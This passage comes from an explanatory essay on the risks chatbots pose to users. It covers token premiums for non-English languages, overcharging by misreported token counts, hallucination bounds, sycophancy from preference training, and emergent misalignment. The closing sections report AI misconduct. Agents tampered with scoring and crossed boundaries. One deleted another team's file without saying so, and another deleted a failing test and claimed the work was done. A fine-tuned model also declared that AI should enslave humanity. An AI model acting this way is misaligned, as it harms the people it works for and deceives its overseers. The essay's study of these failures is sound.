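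Somide's premium differs slightly from the formula above because it compares tokens per word, and a word can carry more meaning in one language than in another. Churchill and Skiena compared whole sentences on GPT-4o's tokenizer, which GPT-5 shares, and got a premium of 5.91 for Amharic, while Somide got 7.36. The lower figure is the better guide to how much of a conversation fits in the context window. By that measure, a window of 128,000 tokens holds as much in Amharic as about 21,700 tokens hold in English.

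In *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) counted the tokens in 2,009 FLORES sentences for 25 combinations of Indian language and script. A few of their results show how much the counts depend on the tokenizer. Sarvam is an Indian company that designs models for the country's languages.

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
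| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
| Marathi | 5.04 | 1.82 | 1.39 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

OpenAI's newer vocabulary cut the premium for Hindi by two-thirds but slightly raised the one for Santali. Sarvam's tokenizer encodes Santali almost as compactly as OpenAI's encodes Marathi, so the language itself is not the obstacle. Somide similarly found that Amharic's premium drops to 2.47 with the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 4. Vocabulary size alone does not explain the improvement, since Gemma 4 has a much larger vocabulary than Qwen 3, a Chinese model, but a higher premium for N'Ko (8.73 versus 5.96).

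A vocabulary has limited room, and Sarvam can concentrate on India while OpenAI serves the whole world. That is a fair reason for Indian languages to need some extra tokens on OpenAI's tokenizer, but it hardly explains why Odia needs almost three times as many tokens as Bengali on the same tokenizer.

### What the premium does to users

Arimbur and colleagues illustrate the cost with an imaginary customer-support bot that handles 100,000 chats a month on GPT-4o. They assume each English chat takes 800 input tokens and 400 output tokens. At OpenAI's list prices in November 2026, $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a month of English chats costs $600, or INR 56,640. The same chats in Marathi cost INR 102,829.

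This estimate assumes that the bot replies in Marathi, that formal FLORES sentences are a good guide to support chats, and that OpenAI gives no discounts for reused text. It also leaves out the system prompt. Including a fixed English prompt would make the relative difference smaller, because the prompt costs the same whatever language the customer writes in. The choice of model affects the cost more than the language does. On Sarvam's 105B model, the Marathi chats would cost about INR 5,000. Arimbur and colleagues did not compare the quality of the answers.

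The business pays this bill. An end user typically has a free account or pays a flat fee, so the cost affects her indirectly, if at all. The business might respond by raising its prices, switching to a cheaper model, keeping less of each conversation, or offering the service only in English.

Lost context was a bigger worry when context windows were smaller. Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has a window of a million tokens. Even in a language with a premium of 5.91, that window would hold as much text as 169,000 tokens hold in English, and few conversations about someone's health run that long. But a deployer that pays by the token pays for earlier messages again each time it sends them to the model, though often at a discount. It therefore has a reason to keep less of the history, especially in the languages with the highest premiums.

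The evidence is mixed on whether a high premium is also a sign of worse answers. Somide compared the premiums of 15 African languages with GPT-4o's scores on published tests and found almost no correlation (r = 0.039). Amharic had by far the highest premium and a middling score of 59.3%. Wolof had a premium of only 1.52 but scored 37.0%, probably because the model was trained on so little Wolof text.

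Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, found the opposite tendency. They tested ten models on five school and university subjects in 16 African languages. In all 50 combinations of model and subject, scores were lower in languages that needed more tokens per word. The relationship was statistically significant in 24 combinations, and in 12 after a correction for the number of tests.

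The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Somide looked only at GPT-4o, and none of the five results that Lundin and colleagues report for GPT-4o remains significant after their correction. Lundin and colleagues also warn that languages with high premiums tend to have little training text, which could lower the scores by itself. An Amharic speaker therefore has good evidence that she can fit less text in the context window and gets slower answers, but she cannot conclude from the premium that the answers are less accurate.

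### A new tokenizer at the old price

A developer can also change how many tokens a text takes by giving a new model a new tokenizer. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and kept the prices it had charged for Opus 4.6: a million tokens cost $5 as input and $25 as output. Anthropic disclosed in the launch announcement that the same input could take roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the type of content, and advised customers to measure the difference on their own traffic.

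Some customers found larger increases. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison counted 1.46 times as many tokens for a system prompt, but only 1.08 times as many for a long PDF. In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville compared over a million requests from customers who had switched from Opus 4.6, using the records of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. The new tokenizer produced 32–45% more tokens, but bills for prompts of more than 2,000 tokens rose by only 12–27%, mainly because Anthropic charges much less for text it has recently processed. Bills for shorter prompts fell slightly because the new model gave shorter answers to them.

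Claude Sonnet 5 brought a similar change two months later, again at an unchanged standard price. Anthropic's documentation puts the increase in tokens at approximately 30%. Willison (2026), in *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*, ran the Universal Declaration of Human Rights through the old and new tokenizers. The English version took 42% more tokens, the Spanish 33% more and the Chinese 1% more. On his counts, the Chinese premium fell from about 1.42 to 1.01, but only because English had become more expensive, so Chinese readers gained nothing. A developer that publishes its premiums should therefore also publish the English token count, because otherwise a worse tokenizer could appear fairer.

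Prices can also fall. According to Anthropic, work on the later Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less than on Opus 5 for customers who pay by the token.

### Counts that customers cannot check

Anthropic told its customers about the new tokenizer, and they could confirm the effect with its counting tool. A dishonest company could instead report more tokens than its model had produced. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) explains why this would be hard to notice. Suppose the model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The company could report four tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much, while the customer would see the same word.

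They treat this as a *principal-agent problem*, in which one party pays another for work the payer cannot observe. In their model, the company's profit on an answer is its revenue from the tokens it reports, minus the cost of generating the answer and any cost of disguising the count. Generating the answer costs the same whatever count the company reports, so with a fixed price per token, each extra token it reports adds to its profit unless the disguise costs more than it brings in.

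Requiring companies to publish the probabilities from which their models drew each token would only partly prevent overcharging. Customers could then challenge an absurd way of splitting a word. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known, but a company can overcharge without finding the longest one. Their shortcut overcharged customers of one small model by up to 11.2% when the model could generate quite unlikely tokens, and by only 0.28% when its output was more restricted.

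They propose charging by the character. For a company to gain nothing by reporting a different split of the same text into tokens, every split must earn it the same amount. Because the text can be split into single characters, the price of a token must equal the sum of the prices of its characters. They prove that, among pricing schemes that add up a price for each token, only schemes that meet this condition remove the incentive to misreport.

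Charging the same price for every character would also stop customers from paying more just because a tokenizer breaks their language into small pieces. The company would bear that cost instead, and Artola Velasco and colleagues found that profit margins fell on answers to non-English prompts. The company might respond by neglecting those languages, or by charging more for their characters, which is consistent with the proof. It could still earn more by making its model wordier.

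Companies have an incentive to misreport their token counts, but Artola Velasco and colleagues present no evidence that any do. Misreporting would breach a company's contracts and could ruin its reputation. The researchers reply that carmakers falsified emissions data despite similar deterrents, and that small companies selling access to models have less reputation to lose. Their reply is a reason to want audits, but not to assume that bills are false.

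*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), a follow-up by three of the same researchers, describes an audit in which an outsider compares the number of tokens the company reports with the number its model would usually need for the same text. In their experiments, this exposed misreporting within about 70 answers, with less than a 5% chance of accusing an honest company. But the auditor needs the model's probabilities, which ordinary customers of a closed model do not have. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that auditors who depend on the company for their evidence can check only whether its reports are consistent with one another.

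### Who could accept these risks

A business that buys access by the token comes closest to passing the five tests. It agrees to a price per token, receives a count with each request, and can try a new model on its own documents before moving its customers to it. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic also disclosed a range for the likely increase in tokens. A business whose documents took 46% more tokens could complain that the range was too narrow, but Anthropic had advised it to measure the increase. If it went ahead, it accepted the risk of a higher bill but not of false counts, just as Feinberg's dinner host, by inviting a guest, accepts the risk of spilled coffee but not of smashed crockery.

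For some end users, the tokenization premium is too small for acceptance to matter. A Hindi speaker who asks short questions will probably never fill the context window, and may not notice that the answers are a little slower. A reasonable person in her position might not care how large the premium is, in which case the risk isn't material and nobody needs her consent.

The premium does matter to an end user who relies on a long conversation in a language with a high premium. She fails nearly every test for having accepted the risk. The consumer terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not mention the subject. OpenAI publishes its vocabulary, but as a file for programmers to download, which is of no practical use to her. Anthropic and Google do not publish theirs, although businesses can ask for token counts. Somide wants developers to release figures for each language, and *Measuring the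 Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) recommends putting them in model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models.

That would take little work, since anyone with the vocabulary can count tokens without running the model. The figures would be approximate because they vary with the type of text. For example, Roy and colleagues measured 1.72 for Hindi and 1.56 for Bengali on programming lessons with GPT-4o's tokenizer, whereas Arimbur and colleagues found a higher figure for Bengali than for Hindi on general text. But such variation is too small to account for the difference between 1.6 and 5.9.

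Publishing the number would satisfy the disclosure test for businesses but would help end users much less. A premium of 5.91 means little to someone who has never heard of tokens, and seeing it would not have prompted the woman in Addis Ababa to mention her allergy again. To understand the risk, she needs to know when the model stops receiving her earlier messages. Her deployer could detect this, because its software decides which messages to send, and could show a notice in Amharic at that point in the chat.

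A user's freedom to refuse depends on which languages she knows and which chatbots she can get. Someone who also writes good English can avoid the premium by switching to English. Someone who writes only Amharic could look for a chatbot that runs on Gemma 4, but she would first have to learn that tokenizers differ. Someone who writes only in N'Ko has no good alternative, since even the best tokenizer Somide tested needs about six times as many tokens for N'Ko as for English.

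She has also authorised nothing beyond using the product, and even if she has accepted slow answers, she has not accepted a model that no longer has her medical history in its context. A deployer may reply that it cannot rebuild another company's tokenizer, and that a slow chatbot in Amharic that loses earlier context is better than none. Both points are reasonable and may justify offering the service, but they do not justify leaving her unaware of the limit, because the deployer can measure it in advance and warn her when she reaches it.

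## Risks from pretraining

A model trained only on true sentences can still produce false ones. Pretraining adjusts the model to give a higher probability to each token that actually comes next, so it learns whatever recurs in the text, such as spelling, grammar, the layout of a medicine leaflet and the capital of Ethiopia. A birthday that appears in only one obituary does not recur. If the training text never included Adam Kalai's birthday, the model has overwhelming evidence that a date follows the words "Adam Kalai was born on", but no evidence about which date. It spreads the probability across the calendar, and the software picks a date that is probably wrong.

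Language models can produce plausible falsehoods, which researchers call *hallucinations*. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Someone reading such an answer sees the date but not the tiny probability the model gave it, and the sentence is as fluent as one about Einstein's birthday.

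### The lower bound on errors

A team from OpenAI and Georgia Tech argues that pretraining produces errors even when the training text contains none. *Nature* published a revised version of the argument in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The paper compares generating valid statements with a task that seems easier, telling valid statements from errors.

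Imagine a quiz in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are plausible errors picked at random. Anyone can use a language model to sort them, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability greater than 1 divided by the number of plausible errors. The share of items that this method sorts wrongly sets a minimum for how often the model generates errors:

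error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (valid statements ÷ plausible errors) − δ

The fraction is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures *miscalibration*, the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in real text.

The proof covers both kinds of mistake the method can make. If the method accepts an error, the model gives that error at least twice its probability in the quiz and will generate it correspondingly often. If the method rejects valid statements, the model must have given them low probability. A calibrated model must still give its low-probability statements, taken together, as much probability as they have in real text. The valid ones are too few to use up that probability, so most of the remainder goes to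 errors.

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, nobody can do better than chance on those missing from the training text. The difficulty is estimating how many are missing. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used a method of Alan Turing's. If 20 of the 100 birds someone has seen belong to species she has seen only once, then roughly one in five of her next sightings will be of a new species. Similarly, the *singleton rate*, the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training examples, estimates how often a question will be about a fact the model has never met. The later work adds questions and "I don't know" answers, and gives this bound, which holds with at least 99% probability:

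error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here *N* is the number of training examples and *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else, so the singleton rate is 20%. The term for wrong answers subtracts 0.5 percentage points and the term for sample size subtracts 1.5. If δ is one percentage point, the pretrained model will give a false birthday at least 17% of the time when each person comes up in questions as often as in the training text. With only a million statements and the same singleton rate, the minimum falls to about 7%. Capitals of countries are repeated so often in the text that their singleton rate is practically zero, so the bound sets no minimum for them, and models rarely get them wrong.

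The bound doesn't apply to the question the woman in Addis Ababa asked. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so *E* is 1 and the formula subtracts 200 percentage points. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions with exactly one right option and no way to decline. With two options, the error rate is at least the lowest that any model of the same design could achieve at sorting right answers from wrong ones. That minimum depends on whether the facts follow a pattern the model can learn. Drug interactions partly do, since medicines that block the same liver enzyme tend to interact with the same drugs. A model may therefore be right about a pair it has never read about, or may wrongly extend a pattern to an exception.

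### What the bound leaves open

The theorem assumes that the model is calibrated, so a developer cannot cite it to show that its finished chatbot had to give a false answer. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, because a miscalibrated model could predict the training text better by rescaling its probabilities. Later training can undo this. OpenAI's measurements, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for models straight from pretraining. A program that answered from a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

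Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, reply that giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination. They study innovation, the probability that a model assigns to statements outside its training text. In the framework of the 2023 paper, a model that never innovates cannot hallucinate, but it can only repeat its training text. A model that innovates will very probably hallucinate too, and more training text alone won't prevent this.

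Das and Srivastava also point out that the framework is greatly simplified. It does not model questions, and it treats everything in the training text as true. In this framework, a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia does not contain, even a correct one. They argue that more realistic assumptions about questions and false training text would preserve or strengthen the conclusions. But the framework also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is much more realistic for statements about birthdays than for statements about medicines.

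### Why finished models still guess

If chatbots can always say "I don't know", we need to explain why they so seldom do. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by declining to answer. Of ten popular tests they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only a little.

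In one experiment, researchers put 4,326 short factual questions to four leading models of late 2025. They then tested a simple precaution: the model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. For GPT-5, the scores imply that wrong answers fell from 44% of questions to 14%, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. Most users with a medical question would welcome that exchange, but an ordinary leaderboard would rank the model lower for giving fewer right answers. When the researchers took off three points for each error, all four models scored below zero without the precaution, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

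Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question state the penalty for errors, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and decline when it is not. They concede that real users rarely say how sure they need an answer to be. Their explanation also suits OpenAI, since it spreads the blame across the whole field's tests, though OpenAI can choose which scores to pursue. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones.

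Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, doubt that models can solve the problem by declining to answer. A model may correctly estimate that a quarter of its answers are wrong without being able to tell which ones. Their simulation assumed a typical published level of ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. At that level, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. Even the best level usually reported would mean discarding about 28%. GPT-5 lost only a seventh of its correct answers, but a quarter of the answers it still gave were wrong.

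They would rather have models express doubt about particular answers. A useful "I'm not sure" would mean the model would probably answer differently if asked again. They admit that current models do this poorly, and that this kind of doubt cannot reveal an error the model would repeat every time.

### Error rates in 2026

Models have improved quickly at answering from memory. When the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced its factual test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. Artificial Analysis reported that the best model in April 2026, GPT-5.5, answered 57% of the questions correctly. By the start of November, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 68% on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version without the questions that had become too easy.

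The company also publishes a "hallucination rate". Among the questions a model didn't get right, this is the share it answered wrongly instead of declining or giving a partial answer. A 4% rate therefore does not mean that 4% of all answers are false, and a model can lower its rate by declining often. The lowest rate fell from 17% in April to Gemini 4 Argon's 4% in November, but the questions changed, so the comparison is inexact.

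Developers still make very different choices about guessing. Artificial Analysis's published scores imply that Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered only about 5% wrongly, but it got about 59% right, nine points fewer than Fable. Someone who wants as many answers as possible might prefer Fable, while someone asking about medicines has good reason to prefer Carbon. Neither user can learn about this difference from the line under a text box.

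Web search reduces hallucination on hard questions, but less than one might expect. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes a test of 950 questions about court cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each with two follow-up questions. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model tested, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without search and 30% with it. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* explains that search fails if the page lacks the necessary fact, or if the model had too little training in the page's language to extract it. The second problem could easily occur with a page in Amharic.

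Everyday questions are easier. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* (2025) reports that 4.8% of answers from GPT-5's reasoning version contained a major error, compared with 22.0% for the earlier o3. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI announced in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance. Blake's *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (2026) reports a newer result from OpenAI's internal tests, where factual errors fell from 53.6% to 16.7% with GPT-6.1 Terra.

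These tests use different questions and definitions, so nobody can combine their results into one error rate. Models have still improved, which makes a general warning harder to interpret, because "can make mistakes" applied to the models of 2023 and still applies to today's, even though today's make mistakes far less often.

### Copied text and inherited bias

Pretraining can also make a model reproduce its training text word for word. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) found that the models had memorised little of most books tested. But Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had memorised the first Harry Potter novel and *1984* almost entirely. Few users would publish a page of Harry Potter by accident, but they might not recognise a passage from a less famous book. Someone who publishes such a passage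 could infringe copyright unknowingly, and the indemnities that protect business customers do not cover her.

Models also learn social prejudices from their training text, as *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* notes. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, varying the description of the patient but not the medical details. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as rich. They also recommended mental health assessments for gay and transgender patients more often than doctors thought necessary. The experiment could not separate the effect of pretraining from that of later training. A user who mentions her income or sexuality may get different advice because of it, and she can't see from a single conversation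 what advice she would otherwise have received.

### Whether "can make mistakes" is enough

Of the risks considered so far, false answers about rare facts are the one the user can most plausibly be said to have accepted. The deployer warns her about mistakes on the same screen as the answer, and she can usually refuse the risk by asking someone else. The warning about "mistakes" also clearly covers a wrong guess. Authorisation is less certain, because asking a question after reading the warning shows that she was willing to risk a false answer, but does not clearly show that she agreed to bear every loss that followed.

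A warning that the model may make mistakes does not naturally cover copied text or bias. A paragraph copied perfectly may contain no mistakes, and a reader who expects occasional errors would not expect them to depend on whether she has said she is poor.

Users may not understand the risk of ordinary false answers well enough to be said to accept it. Suppose a chatbot gets 1% of questions about common medicines wrong and 30% of those about rare combinations, and one question in ten is about a rare combination. Its overall error rate is 3.9%. A user who learned that figure would be better informed than one who saw only "can make mistakes", but she would badly underestimate the danger of asking about a rare combination. She would also need to know which kind of question she had asked. Most people can guess that a chatbot is more reliable on capitals than on the birthdays of obscure researchers,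 but a patient who takes two medicines every day has no reason to think the combination is rare.

She can't reliably tell from an answer's tone whether the model is unsure. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. A second answer that matched the first wouldn't prove much either, since two random guesses at a yes-or-no question agree half the time. A warning under every answer gives no information about any particular one, which is the same defect Yona and colleagues find in a model that hedges uniformly.

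A deployer can still argue that checking protects the user whatever caused the error, and that the user knows which answers matter even if she does not know which facts are rare. This may be enough to leave the loss with a user who could easily have checked, but it is a weaker argument against someone who turned to the chatbot because checking was difficult or impossible. It also assumes that a warning she has seen under hundreds of correct answers still prompts her to check. Researchers have tested other wordings, but no fixed wording can show which answer was a guess.

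A deployer can sometimes warn the user about a particular answer. For example, it could have the model answer a medical question twice and show a notice when the answers conflict, which would give the user a reason to check. If she ignored the notice, she would have accepted the risk much more fully than if she had only read a general warning. The check would still miss some confident errors, and she could accept that risk as well if the deployer told her about it.

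## Risks from fine-tuning

Asking a model a medical question twice exposes some guesses, but not errors prompted by the question's wording. The woman in Addis Ababa wrote that she supposed her two medicines could be combined. If fine-tuning had left the model inclined to agree with people, it would probably have said yes both times. Researchers call this inclination *sycophancy*. A sycophantic model endorses a user's mistaken belief, or flatters her, when it should correct her. Developers don't aim for sycophancy, but it can result from the ordinary method of training a model on people's preferences.

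### From preferences to a reward

Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. The widely used Bradley-Terry formula connects their choices to the scores given by the *reward model*, the model that learns to predict what raters like:

probability that raters choose A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. Rearranging the formula gives the gap between the scores:

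score of A − score of B = ln(share choosing A ÷ share choosing B)

Suppose a user states a false belief, and 60% of the time raters choose an answer that agrees with her over one that corrects her. The log-odds in favour of agreeing are ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41.

Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × score), where β is the strength of the training. In the example, the raters' slight preference for agreement means that each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. A model that used to agree with the false belief in 20% of its answers will do so in 27% of them if β is 1, and in 66% if β is 5.

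The effect of training depends heavily on how often the model agreed beforehand. If it had agreed only 1% of the time, the same training at β = 5 would raise the figure to about 7%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that there is little to amplify when a model is confident of the facts. Users are therefore most at risk on subjects where pretraining left the model unsure, which could easily include a rare pair of medicines.

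Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answers. But even if raters mildly favour agreement in most cases, their firm rejection of the worst flattery can outweigh that preference, because the reward depends on the average log-odds of their choices. If they choose the agreeable answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are about −0.09, and gentle training will push towards correction.

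The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected her, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers then selected the highest-scoring of several replies, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest. So preference training can also make a model more truthful, and would have done so on most of these questions.

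A developer can correct the reward by subtracting a penalty from answers that agree with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.41 would keep the model at its original rate of 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest sufficient penalty changes the rest of the model's behaviour as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. Applying the penalty requires software that reliably detects agreement, which is hard when an answer agrees only by leaving something out.

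### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect ratings from the people who asked the questions. In April 2025 OpenAI used these ratings as an additional reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including ones to memory and data freshness, had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A shorter OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

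Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' reaction, a decision it later called wrong. User approval is a poor test for sycophancy because sycophancy makes people like the answers more.

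The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had recognised the problem, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The repair was fast, since the faulty model was in use for at most about five days, but ChatGPT had some 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, so even a user who had studied it would have expected the model not to be sycophantic. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before release, to hold back models with behaviour problems, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

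### What flattery does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that the problem extends well beyond one update. The 11 models it tested endorsed what users had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than human advisers did. On 2,000 online forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

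Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States tested the effects of flattering replies. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The table compares people who received flattering replies with people who received replies that found fault with them.

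| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with friendly or machine-like wording | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

People rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the two experiments that used only AI replies, they also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Those who believed a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed it came from a person, but it influenced them just as much.

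The experiment measured the effect of flattery but did not trace the flattery to fine-tuning. According to the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), both chatbots in the live chat were GPT-4o with added instructions, one to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. No group talked to a neutral chatbot, so some of the preference for the flattering one may reflect a dislike of being told off. But the flattering chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do, so it was not an extreme case.

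### The cost of a warm manner

Fine-tuning a model for a friendly tone can also make it less accurate, even if nobody rewards agreement. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations more warmly, with instructions to preserve their content and accuracy. They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on these rewrites. They asked each model 1,625 questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, both before and after fine-tuning.

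The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. The difference between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and was 11 points when it stated a wrong belief. Someone who is ill, upset and mistaken may be the person who most wants a kind model, but is also about the worst placed to consult one trained this way.

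To check whether any fine-tuning would do the same damage, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Warmth therefore seems to have caused the damage, though the two styles could differ in other ways. Using a system prompt to tell a model to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect.

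Scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except in the smallest model. A business that fine-tunes a chatbot to sound friendlier could run those tests, find nothing wrong and release a model that makes more medical errors than the one it bought. Ibrahim and colleagues caution that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training, and that users may rarely express distress and ask a factual question in the same message.

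### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on one subject sometimes changes its behaviour on unrelated subjects. This is *emergent misalignment*, and it surprised the researchers who found it. Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming examples whose answers contained security flaws that the user was not warned about. The model then sometimes gave dangerous advice or declared that AI should enslave humanity when asked unrelated questions. It did so in about a fifth of its answers to a selected set of questions, while the original model almost never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model seems to have generalised from the apparent intention behind the code, since the flaws were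 the same in both cases.

In *Persona features control emergent misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, Wang and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with other kinds of bad advice and linked it to a pattern of internal activity that resembles a malicious character. Developers can monitor that pattern for early warning, and further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour.

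A responsible developer would not knowingly train on sabotaged code, so these experiments provide little evidence of how often users meet the problem. It is more likely to arise by accident, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching a goal, and a model can sometimes collect the reward by cheating. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, cites an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

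### How often models cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models acting as *agents*, meaning they carried out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating included tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries the agent should have respected (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

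| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These rates come from test scenarios, and ordinary work may give models less incentive to misbehave. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that the conversion was complete.

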